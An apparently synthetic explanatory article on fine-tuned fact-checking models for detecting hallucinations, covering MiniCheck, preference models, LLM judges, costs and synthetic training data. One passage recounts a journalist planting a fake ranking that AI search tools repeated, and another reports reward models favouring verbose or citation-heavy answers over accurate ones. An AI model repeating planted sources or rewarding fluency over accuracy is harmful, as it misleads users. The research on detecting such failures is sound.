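# Fine-tuned fact-checking models for grounding and hallucination detection

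## What a grounded fact-checker does

A grounded fact-checker is an AI model that reads a document and a statement and decides whether the document supports the statement. It is mainly used to check text written by other AI models. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when they have no basis for what they write. When one of them summarises a report or answers a question from a web page, some of its sentences go beyond the source or misstate it. For these checkers, such a sentence counts as a hallucination even if it is true. The word is also used more broadly, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a public ranking of models on this task, uses "grounded factuality" for the narrower question of whether a document supports a statement.

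A checker tests a *claim*, usually one sentence of a model's output, against a *grounding document*. Developers build a checker by *fine-tuning* a general language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on examples of one task. Here, the examples are documents and claims labeled with the correct verdict. The best-known checkers come from *MiniCheck* (2024) and bear the paper's name. The strongest of the original ones has 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model, and it returns only a verdict.

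### From a score to a verdict

*MiniCheck* defines the task as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if the document D supports the claim c and 0 if it does not. The model produces a score, which for most checkers is between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. For the 770-million-parameter model, the score is the probability it assigns to the answer "1" given the document and the claim.

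The default threshold is 0.5, so a claim that scores 0.83 counts as supported and one that scores 0.31 as unsupported. A user who worries more about missed errors than about false alarms can raise the threshold to 0.9, and then both claims count as unsupported. In practice, most scores are close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold affect few verdicts. The score is the model's confidence that the document establishes the whole claim, so 0.83 does not mean that the document supports 83% of it.

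Grounded fact-checkers usually give one of two verdicts, supported or unsupported. They descend from research on *entailment*, which normally sorts pairs of texts into three classes: entailed, contradicted and neutral. One text entails another if a reader of the first would accept the second as true. Checkers usually merge the last two classes into "unsupported". If a page says a shop opens at nine, then "the shop opens at ten" and "the shop sells bread" are both unsupported, although the page contradicts the first claim and doesn't mention the second. *MiniCheck* drops the distinction because contradictions are rare in its test data.

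There are often several documents, so the checker scores the claim against each and keeps the highest score. If a search returns three pages and the claim scores 0.04, 0.91 and 0.12, the result is 0.91 and the claim passes. Taking the highest score makes sense when most of the pages are irrelevant, because those pages should not count against the claim. But one supporting page is enough for the claim to pass even if another page contradicts it, and every extra page is another chance for a mistaken high score.

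A claim can also fail when checked against each document separately if one document supports its first half and another supports its second. *MiniCheck* assumes that every supported claim has a single document that supports all of it. When this isn't true, a user can combine the documents and check the claim against the combined text, though none of the datasets in the paper required this.

The method also checks each sentence on its own, but many sentences can't be understood without their context. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that answers questions about George Harrison's first solo album and replies, "he was 25 years old". Someone has to rewrite that sentence to name Harrison and the album's release before anyone can check it. This kind of rewriting is called *decontextualisation*.

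### Support and truth

Rashkin and colleagues also offer a test of support, which is to put "according to this document" in front of the claim and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree. For example, suppose a paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. A reader would agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though the reader has to subtract to get his age. Support therefore covers what follows from the text by ordinary inference as well as what the text states outright.

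It is not always clear how much inference to allow. In a harder example from the same paper, the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, and the text lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The sum is correct, but the reader must already know that these three films make up the trilogy, and must assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. The definition does not settle such cases, because it requires a reader's agreement "with a chosen level of confidence", and people will choose different levels.

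The test doesn't check whether the document is correct. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of a dozen methods for checking text against a source, follows the same strict rule. It argues that judgements about the real world depend on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, whereas whether a given text supports a claim is a better-defined question. Under this rule, a claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

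A true claim can be unsupported. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election. One model's summary put it in 2016, which was right, and Maynez and colleagues still class the date as a hallucination. (The same summary renamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin", so it had other problems.)

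Most of what summarisers added in 2020 was false, so flagging the true additions as well did little harm. When Maynez and colleagues had human annotators check summaries of 500 articles, over 90% of the material that came from outside the article was wrong. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites this finding to justify treating every unsupported addition as an error. But Maynez and colleagues also saw a larger share of true additions from models with broad prior training. Today's models contain far more knowledge, so an unsupported detail is presumably weaker evidence of a falsehood than it was then. A checker that follows the strict definition still flags true additions, although Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them.

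A source can also fully support a false claim. In 2024 Google's AI-written search summaries gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that hardly any web pages addressed the question, that one of the few was satire republished on a geological software provider's site, and that the summary had "faithfully linked" to it.

In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain produced the same effect on purpose with a post on a personal website. The post ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first. Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. A checker given that post as its grounding document should label the ranking "supported", which would be correct by the checker's own definition.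 Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures, and anyone who deploys a checker has to find those measures elsewhere.

### One operation for three kinds of task

*MiniCheck* treats checking summaries and checking chatbot answers as the same operation, M(D, c), which tests whether a document D supports a claim c. Only the origin of D differs. Researchers had long treated the two as different problems.

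In summarisation, each sentence of the summary is a claim, and the original article is the grounding document for all of them. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system searches for relevant passages and then writes its answer from them, so those passages are the grounding documents. When a model answers from memory, the search for evidence happens afterwards, and each claim in the answer gets its own set of documents.

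Searching afterwards can require many checks. FActScore, a 2023 method for assessing AI-written biographies, splits each biography into *atomic facts*, the smallest pieces that can be checked separately. *MiniCheck* reports 26 to 41 of them in a biography of 110 to 150 words. Comparing each fact with five documents therefore takes 130 to 205 checks.

When a fact-checker has to search for its own evidence, "unsupported" may mean that the claim is wrong, or only that the search missed the right page. *MiniCheck* excludes the FActScore data from its benchmark for a related reason. The annotators could look at different articles from the ones the system retrieved, so many of their labels appear wrong when checked against the retrieved text.

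Commercial services use much the same interface. The tool described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* takes an answer and up to 200 reference texts and returns a support score. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a single check that scores summaries, paraphrases and answers to questions between 0 and 1 and compares the score with a threshold.

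### The airline sentence

An example from *MiniCheck* shows why checking a claim against a document is harder than it looks. The grounding document is a transcript in which two speakers, Lin and Trippler, discuss airline delays. Lin says some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as "weather and now labor problems". Trippler answers, "I believe those are in their control", then qualifies this: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together."

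A language model summarised the exchange in one sentence: according to some airlines, they can't control things such as the weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The sentence reads well, and nearly every word has a counterpart in the transcript. It contains four atomic facts.

| Atomic fact | Evidence in the transcript | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control | Lin's remark | Supported |
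| Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control | Lin's remark | Supported |
| Experts disagree that weather is beyond the airlines' control | Trippler concedes the point about weather | Unsupported |
| Experts disagree that labour problems are beyond the airlines' control | Trippler's reply, read together with Lin's remark | Supported |

The document has to support the whole claim, so the sentence is "unsupported" even though three of its four facts are supported. Suppose a checker scored the facts separately and gave them 0.97, 0.95, 0.08 and 0.90. A system that averaged the scores would get 0.725 and accept the sentence at a threshold of 0.5. Requiring every fact to pass is equivalent to using the lowest score, 0.08, which is below the threshold.

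To find the error, the checker has to notice that "experts disagree" covers weather as well as labour, although the sentence does not spell that out. It also has to combine lines from two speakers, because "Weather, I understand" means little without Lin's remark about what the airlines will say. A reader who stopped at Trippler's opening words would conclude that the summary was accurate. MiniCheck was trained on data built around these two requirements, and it judges the sentence as a whole, without receiving the list of four facts.

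Even this example is debatable. The summary uses the plural "experts", but only one person dissents in the quoted lines, and the paper doesn't treat this as an error.

### Where checkers came from

The first attempts applied existing entailment models to summaries, with poor results. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested two models trained on standard entailment and fact-checking data and got about 52% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. They trained their own model, FactCC, on sentences altered by simple rules, such as swapping a name or number or inserting "not", and it reached 74%. Laban and colleagues then attributed much of the problem to length, because entailment models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences. In one example, such a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document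 entailed a summary whose last sentence had no basis in it. Their method, SummaC, compares each summary sentence with each document sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages the results. In the same example, the unsupported sentence scores 0.04 and the other two score 0.98 and 0.99, which gives an average of 0.67. Comparing single sentences is too narrow for cases like the airline exchange, however, and the *MiniCheck* experiments ran SummaC on documents split into paragraphs instead.

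Other researchers checked summaries by asking questions. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) started from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) improved the components of this method. In its example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the document but beat the Bucks in the summary. The method picks "the Bucks" out of the summary, generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", gets "the Rockets" from the document and gives the two answers a low overlap score of 0.20. *TRUE* tested consistency-checking methods on 11 datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing. Large entailment models and question-answering methods did best, combining the two did better still, and every approach struggled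 with long inputs. Developers then began training single models for the task. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples from several language tasks, and MiniCheck (2024) on 35,000, of which 14,000 were synthetic.

By then general language models could also attempt the job. A *prompted judge* is a general model, not fine-tuned for the task, that receives the document, the claim and an instruction to assess whether the document supports the claim. Developers also had *preference models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. A preference model scores an answer for its general appeal, and support by a document is at most one factor in the score.

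## Why train a narrow checker rather than a general judge

A developer who wants to catch unsupported sentences can use a preference model, a prompted judge or a narrow checker. Preference models are the easiest to rule out because they measure which responses people prefer, rather than whether a source supports them. A prompted judge is a serious alternative because a strong general model can return the same kind of verdict as MiniCheck. The argument for training a checker instead is mostly about cost, and it is weaker now than it was in 2024.

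### What a preference score measures

Preference models, also called reward models, exist mainly to train chatbots. Each learns to give every answer a score, r, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a pair of scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.82. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such models, gives the training loss for a pair as log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). In this example, the loss is 0.20 if people chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

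The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 0.82, so no particular score means "acceptable". The added constant can even differ between prompts, because the training only compares answers to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 may therefore mean different things for an answer about tax law and an answer about football. A developer can choose a cut-off using labelled examples, but the training doesn't ensure that it will work for new questions. MiniCheck's default threshold makes sense because the model learns from absolute labels.

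The formula also produces a winner when both answers are wrong. Suppose two summaries of the airline interview both claim that experts disagree about the weather. One will probably score higher, perhaps because it reads better, and the result looks the same as when an accurate summary beats an inaccurate one.

A preference score also covers the whole answer. If one sentence in ten is unsupported, the score may drop a little, but it doesn't show which sentence is at fault. A checker judges each sentence separately and flags the unsupported one. However, *MiniCheck* lists as a limitation that its model does not identify the words in the claim or the document that conflict.

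One part of RewardBench 2 comes close to testing whether a model's scores have a meaningful zero. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin wider than the spread among the right answers. The best models in the published ranking get about 90 out of 100, and some otherwise strong ones get about 67. So a preference model can clearly separate right from wrong answers to one question, but the test doesn't require the dividing score to be the same for every question.

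### Whether preferences track accuracy

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that annotators often choose fluent or confident answers even when those answers are wrong. Its method adds a factuality label to each answer and swaps the preferred and rejected answers when annotators chose the wrong one. The labels have to come from another source because the preferences don't contain them.

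Readers take citations as a sign of support, so they are a good place to look for this problem. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks from a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models with web search and chose the better answer. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. When the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations were added to the statistical model of voters' preferences, their coefficients were 0.285 and 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much extra preference as supporting ones. These are correlations, and the automatic check makes mistakes. Still, a preference model trained on these votes would get little training signal to distinguish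 the two kinds of citation.

The problem with preference data depends a good deal on who votes, and experts do better. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions, and these voters clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.334 in Search Arena. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They found that researchers slightly favoured answers that drew on a wider variety of sources, but that an increase of one standard deviation in the total number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

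It also depends on whether the voter can see the sources. Developers often use language models as cheap substitutes for human voters, so Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four of them. The researchers who voted could open the cited papers, but the models were given only the answers and could not verify any citations. All four models still rewarded variety of sources more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation against 1.8. Two of them, Gemma and Qwen, also strongly favoured longer answers.

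Preference models can learn from their training data to favour features such as structure and length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and prompted judges favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for vague answers and answers full of jargon. The study linked these biases to patterns in the training pairs. Further training on pairs that countered the patterns reduced average miscalibration by only 6.9%.

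Some reward models can still judge facts well. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some of the wrong answers contain a model's natural mistakes, and others come from models instructed to add subtle errors. Two language models labelled each answer independently, and Malik and colleagues kept only the labels on which both agreed. LMUnit, a judge with 72 billion parameters, had the top score in their 2025 ranking, 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 (82.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (75.5%), two general models that Malik and colleagues prompted as judges. Other reward models score much lower. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the same test minus 100 cases, with 55.4% for the 32-billion-parameter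 RRM and 39.8% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

The labelling method probably inflates these scores, because any error that both labelling models missed was labelled accurate, and cases where they disagreed were dropped. *RM-Bench* (2024) used human annotators instead. Its developers took correct answers from GPT-4o, had a model insert factual errors into copies, and asked the annotators to confirm that the originals were right and the copies wrong. Only 183 of 519 prompts were kept. Since each wrong answer is an altered copy of the right one, the two differ mainly in accuracy.

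Both benchmarks test factual knowledge without supplying a grounding document, so a good score is not evidence that a model would detect a true statement that the source doesn't support. A reward model with a perfect score could still accept the election date in the Goldsmith summary, which is correct but unsupported.

### What fine-tuning does to a general judge

Developers have also fine-tuned small open models to judge answers of any kind, as cheap replacements for GPT-4. Huang, Qu and colleagues tested four of these in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024): JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Their results at first seem to count against fine-tuned checkers too.

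Each judge did well on the test set that came with it. JudgeLM gave the reference verdict on 82% of its own pairs of answers, against 84% for GPT-4. Prometheus grades one answer at a time, and its grades had a 0.86 correlation with the reference grades, against 0.74 for GPT-4. Both judges did far worse on each other's tests. JudgeLM's grades on the Prometheus test had a correlation of only 0.40 with the reference grades. Prometheus gave the reference verdict on 25% of JudgeLM's pairs when it compared the answers directly, and on 54% when it graded them separately.

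The judges also often chose wrong answers that looked better than the right ones, for instance because they were more fluent or longer. On one set of such pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, the four judges chose correctly only 17% to 23% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 50% for random guessing.

The experiment closest to fact-checking used HaluEval, a collection of hallucinations in answers, summaries and dialogue. Auto-J scored 58%, 53% and 63% on the three parts, while GPT-4 scored 73%, 72% and 85%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the instruction to judge factuality with Auto-J's ordinary prompt, Auto-J scored 60%, 53% and 65%, so it was apparently doing the same thing in both cases. Other prompt changes also failed. Adding solved examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82% to 69%, and JudgeLM and PandaLM still used their old output format when the prompt asked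 for reasoning before the verdict.

To find out what the judges had learned, Huang and colleagues trained three new models on the same data: a language model that wrote its verdict as text, the same model with a simple classification layer instead, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size. The three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on JudgeLM's test. Their verdicts matched each other (F1 of 83 to 85) much more closely than they matched GPT-4's (about 65). Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned a general model into a "task-specific classifier" that fits its training data and has lost the ability to follow other instructions. DeBERTa fell clearly behind only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the inputs were too long for it.

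Being limited to the task it was trained on is a serious defect in a general judge, but a grounded fact-checker is largely designed to be that narrow. MiniCheck has only one task, so it loses little if it can no longer grade essays or compare poems. The DeBERTa result is encouraging because it shows that a small model can match a much larger one when the task is fixed. Two of the original MiniCheck models have only 355 million parameters, and one of them is a fine-tuned DeBERTa.

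Part of the criticism still applies. A checker's task stays the same, but its documents and claims change, and a classifier that relies on surface features of its training data can fail on new ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied one version of this problem in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell for every base model and training recipe they tried. Retraining on the newer answers helped, and the retrained judges still judged the older answers well. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training.

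Judging maths answers differs from checking whether a source supports a claim, so the effect may not be the same size here, but the same cause plausibly applies. A checker trained on the mistakes of 2023 models may be worse at spotting those of 2026 models, which are presumably rarer and subtler. Anyone who relies on a checker for years will probably need to retrain or replace it.

### What a check costs

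Price matters because even a short biography can need 130 to 205 checks, as the FActScore figures showed. *MiniCheck* reports the 2024 cost of running various models on its benchmark of about 13,000 items. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports late-2025 costs for 1,200 items, and the models it compares include its own checker with 8 billion parameters. Both studies priced their checkers at $0.80 per hour of GPU time and the large commercial models at their providers' fees.

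| Model | Year | Cost of the run | Cost per 1,000 checks | Cost per biography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | $107 | $8.23 | $1.07–1.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | $4.75 | $0.37 | $0.05–0.07 |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 2024 | $0.24 | $0.02 | under $0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | $15.30 | $12.75 | $1.66–2.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 2025 | $1.20 | $1.00 | $0.13–0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking | 2025 | $0.80 | $0.67 | $0.09–0.14 |
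| FaithLens (8 billion parameters) | 2025 | $0.10 | $0.08 | $0.01–0.02 |

The last two columns are calculated from the cost of each run, assuming that a check in a biography is about as long as an average check in the benchmark. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which costs more because providers charge for the extra text.

In 2024, GPT-4 cost about 450 times as much as MiniCheck. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 cost about 150 times as much as FaithLens. The gap narrowed partly because FaithLens costs four or five times as much per check as MiniCheck did. FaithLens is ten times the size of MiniCheck and generates reasoning and an explanation before its verdict.

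Few people need the most expensive model for this job, so the cheap ones make a better comparison. In 2024, GPT-3.5 cost 20 times as much as MiniCheck. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking cost about 8 times as much as FaithLens, and with thinking it cost about 12 times as much. The 2025 ratios are rough because Si and colleagues round costs to the nearest ten cents, so the factor of 8 could be anything from 5 to 17. The accuracy gap changed more than the cost gap. The cheap models of 2024 were clearly less accurate than MiniCheck, but DeepSeek with thinking came within about two points of FaithLens.

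Whether a factor of 8 in cost matters depends on volume. Someone who checks a hundred biographies would save about $10 by using FaithLens instead of DeepSeek with thinking turned off, which doesn't justify training a model or even installing one. A service that writes and checks a million such texts a day would save roughly $100,000 a day. Volumes can also get very large when developers use a checker's verdicts to train another model.

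At low volumes the general model can be cheaper. The figure of $0.80 an hour assumes that the GPU is always busy. Renting one around the clock costs $19.20 a day whether or not any claims arrive. DeepSeek with thinking turned off costs less than that for up to about 29,000 checks a day, enough for 140 to 220 biographies. A small checker such as MiniCheck can avoid the rental cost by sharing hardware that the user already has.

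Splitting or rewriting claims before checking them widens the cost gap between GPT-4 and a small checker. The 2024 run with GPT-4 cost $107 with the original claims, $161 when claims were rewritten to stand alone, and $212 when every claim was split into atomic facts. With a small checker, the extra verdicts cost almost nothing, although a general model usually still does the splitting and rewriting.

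Privacy and reproducibility are also reasons to use a narrow checker. Huang and colleagues point out that sending text to a commercial model can leak private information, and that results are hard to reproduce when nobody outside the company can inspect the model. A hospital can run a downloaded checker on its own machines and get the same scores next year. Large models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek's, have the same advantages but need far more hardware.

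### The case for a general model

A prompted judge is ready as soon as someone writes the instruction, but a fine-tuned checker needs training data. MiniCheck used 35,000 training examples, and Si and colleagues filtered 52,000 down to 28,000. A team with an unusual kind of document may have none.

It is also easier to change the definition of support with a general model. A user who wants to accept true claims that are missing from the source, as Maynez and colleagues did, can edit a sentence in a general judge's prompt, whereas a fine-tuned checker needs new labels and more training. Adding the new rule to the checker's prompt may not help, as it didn't for Auto-J.

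Good instructions can improve a general model a great deal. Yue and colleagues developed a method that writes them automatically from 100 labelled cases. A language model reviews a judge's attempts at the cases and drafts several judging procedures. The method keeps the procedures that score best on those cases, adds more specific principles and selects again. The resulting text is added to the judge's prompt, without changing the judge's parameters. On the factuality part of RewardBench 2, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 69.1% to 84.4% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 52.2% to 64.3%, on cases the method had not used. A hundred labelled cases is a small fraction of what MiniCheck needed. Instructions can also lower accuracy. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote new criteria for every question, its score fell to 65.0%. The test involves no grounding document, so it is unclear how much the method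 would help a judge check whether a document supports a claim.

The strongest argument for general models may be that they keep improving without any effort from the user. On the 12 support-checking tests that Si and colleagues used, macro-F1 rose from 76.1 for GPT-4o to 83.0 for GPT-4.1 and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. A user could get those gains by changing the model name in their software. A checker does not improve after its training ends. Better general models do lead to better checkers, because developers use them to write training data, but someone still has to build the new checker.

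### Jev, one model for many failures

So far, general models have cost more than narrow ones. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, is meant to be both cheap and general. It takes a text and a list of questions and returns a probability for each possible answer, without generating any text. One call can include dozens of questions.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used 44 benchmarks with 7,193 examples to test Jev on ten kinds of failure in AI models, including flattery, leaks of private information and hallucination. Six of the benchmarks concern hallucination, three of them from LLM-AggreFact. Jev got no solved examples and no training for the individual tasks. For most benchmarks, it answered a yes-or-no question made by inserting a short description of the failure into a fixed template.

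On the 31 benchmarks where this question applied, the median AUROC was 0.886. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. More specific questions added only 0.006 at the median. This is a good result for one model across so many tasks, but it is weak evidence that Jev could replace a fact-checker, because the median pools all ten kinds of failure and the two baselines, response length and a word-frequency classifier, were simple. Jev beat the better of the two on 25 of the 31 benchmarks, but MiniCheck would be a much stronger baseline on the hallucination sets.

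Jev also has a milder form of the problem with preference scores. It ranks examples well, but the right threshold varies from task to task. On a typical benchmark, its average probability differed from the true failure rate by 12.5 percentage points. Choosing the threshold with ten labelled examples raised the median F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.71 to 0.79. The gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, and F1 fell slightly on those with validated labels. *MiniCheck* uses a threshold of 0.5 on all ten of its datasets, and tuning the threshold for each one leads to similar conclusions.

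On the 19 benchmarks that normally rely on a commercial language model as judge, one pass with Jev cost $0.30, while the judges cost $18.96, about 63 times as much. Some of those judges were expensive models. With every judge repriced at GPT-4o-mini's cheaper rates and Jev limited to one question, the factor fell to 12 overall and 3.3 on the median benchmark. Jev's cost advantage over a cheap judge is thus roughly similar to FaithLens's advantage over DeepSeek. Much of a checker's savings may therefore come from returning a score instead of generating text, which a general model can also do. The comparison uses list prices, which may differ from what Jev costs to run.

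Developers can also combine the approaches. Huang and colleagues had a fine-tuned judge assess every case and sent the half on which it was least confident to GPT-4. With JudgeLM as the judge, this raised average accuracy over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, for half the fees. Guo and colleagues similarly found that Jev's median accuracy was 79% overall and 93% on the half of its decisions with the most extreme probabilities. At late-2025 prices, running FaithLens on every claim and GPT-5.2 on the least certain tenth would cost about $1.36 per 1,000 checks, compared with $12.75 for running GPT-5.2 on every claim. The saving is only worthwhile if most of the checker's mistakes are among its uncertain verdicts. If the checker wrongly passes a claim with a probability of 0.99, the stronger model would never see it, and such extreme scores are common.

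## Making the training data

A fine-tuned checker learns from examples that each contain a document, a claim and the correct verdict. Good examples are hard to get because people have labelled fairly few real errors, and the big datasets built for related tasks contain few cases like the airline sentence, where the claim has several parts and the evidence is spread over several lines. Most developers now have a large language model write the examples, and they spend much of their effort getting the labels right.

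### Why existing data falls short

The obvious way to make training data is to have human annotators label real output from language models, but this is slow. Three of the MiniCheck researchers took about 100 seconds to label each example, so one person would need about 390 hours for 14,000 labels. Real output also contains too few errors. In one set of news summaries that *MiniCheck* uses for testing, only 10% of the claims are unsupported, so collecting 7,000 unsupported claims would mean labelling 70,000, which would take over 1,900 hours. Researchers have labelled some real errors, but they mostly use those datasets for testing.

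Developers often avoid this work through distillation, in which a large model labels existing inputs and a small model learns from the labels. That requires a large collection of realistic inputs, which may not exist for this task. In one of the test sets, even the questions for the language models came from experts in 32 fields.

Entailment data is plentiful, but it doesn't transfer well to fact-checking. *MiniCheck* tested this with Flan-T5-Large, the base of its 770-million-parameter checker. After training on 163,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset that people wrote to fool existing models, Flan-T5-Large had a balanced accuracy of 61.4 on human-labelled claims. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50.) An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million entailment examples scored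 61.0. MiniCheck's own checker scored 74.7 with 35,000 examples, so neither more entailment data nor a bigger model made up for the wrong kind of example.

AlignScore was trained on a wider range of existing data, with 4.7 million examples from more than 30 datasets for seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrasing and summarisation. Its developers converted each item into a text, a claim and a label. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) found that some of these conversions were faulty. For example, question-answering datasets usually contain only correct answers, so AlignScore's developers generated wrong ones by hiding the right answer in the passage and having a model answer the question. The model often guessed the right answer or something close to it, so some true claims were labelled false.

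The finished model also had some odd weaknesses. It gave a score of 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Napoleon's wife Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". It gave 0.98 to a correct claim about mountains of "2,000 ft", but 0.02 when the comma was missing.

Wang and colleagues removed four of the datasets, filtered out made-up answers that were too similar to the real ones, and kept at most 20,000 examples from each dataset. That left 452,000 examples, about a tenth of the original number. With the same base model, the smaller set raised the overall AUROC from 83.2 to 84.1. Switching to a base model already trained on entailment raised it to 86.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the base model, but the discarded nine-tenths of the data had evidently been of little use.

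### From a claim to documents

*MiniCheck* takes the opposite approach and builds a small number of examples for this task alone. It has two procedures. The first, claim-to-document, starts with about 400 sentences from Wikipedia and makes up documents to go with them:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when a reader combines them. The prompt includes four solved examples. In one, the fact is that about 1,000 fans fainted at a concert. The first sentence gives the attendance as 20,000, and the second says that about 5% of the audience needed medical attention for fainting.
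3. GPT-4 writes a paragraph in the style of a news article that includes all of these sentences but doesn't state any conclusion drawn from them. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes the paragraph again with one sentence left out. If that sentence was necessary, the new document no longer supports the fact, and so it no longer supports the whole claim.
5. GPT-3.5 merges the facts into every possible subclaim, and the procedure pairs each subclaim with each document.

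One of the Wikipedia claims is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. The claim contains two facts, the number of people and the capacity, and the generated document supports each with two pieces of information. For the first, a caravan of more than 5,000 people had crossed into Mexico, and its members had set up camp in the stadium. For the second, the stadium originally held 1,500 spectators, and a renovation had doubled its capacity. Leaving out each of the four pieces in turn gives four documents that no longer fully support the claim.

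| Document | Over 5,000 were staying there | The capacity is 3,000 | Whole claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the size of the caravan | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the camp in the stadium | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the original capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Without the renovation | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

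Pairing five documents with three claims (each of the two facts alone, and both together) gives at most 15 examples, 7 supported and 8 unsupported. In general, a claim with k facts has 2^k − 1 subclaims and up to 2k + 1 documents, so three facts can give 49 examples and four can give 135. This is how 400 sentences can grow into thousands of examples.

Every claim in the table appears with both verdicts, so a model can't do well by learning which claims sound plausible. The documents differ by only a sentence or so, and a model that checks the number of people but not the capacity will get some rows wrong.

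The labels mostly follow from the way GPT-4 built the documents. *MiniCheck* also has GPT-4 check that each pair of sentences supports its fact and that each complete document mentions all the sentences. Even after repeated attempts, 6% of the pairs failed the first check, and 5% of the documents failed the second. Asking GPT-4 whether a finished document supports the whole claim would be simpler, but that question is harder and GPT-4 makes too many mistakes on it.

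Leaving out a sentence was much less reliable. For each broken document, GPT-4 checked whether the fact still followed from the remaining sentence of the pair together with the claim's other facts. It did in 53% of cases, and the procedure discarded those documents. Writing two sentences that are both necessary is evidently difficult. In another of the prompt's examples, the fact is that investigators are looking into illegal foreign funding of a mayoral campaign. One sentence says the campaign's finances grew before the election. The other says an investigation found that the money came from abroad, which raised questions under campaign law. This second sentence arguably supports most of the fact by itself.

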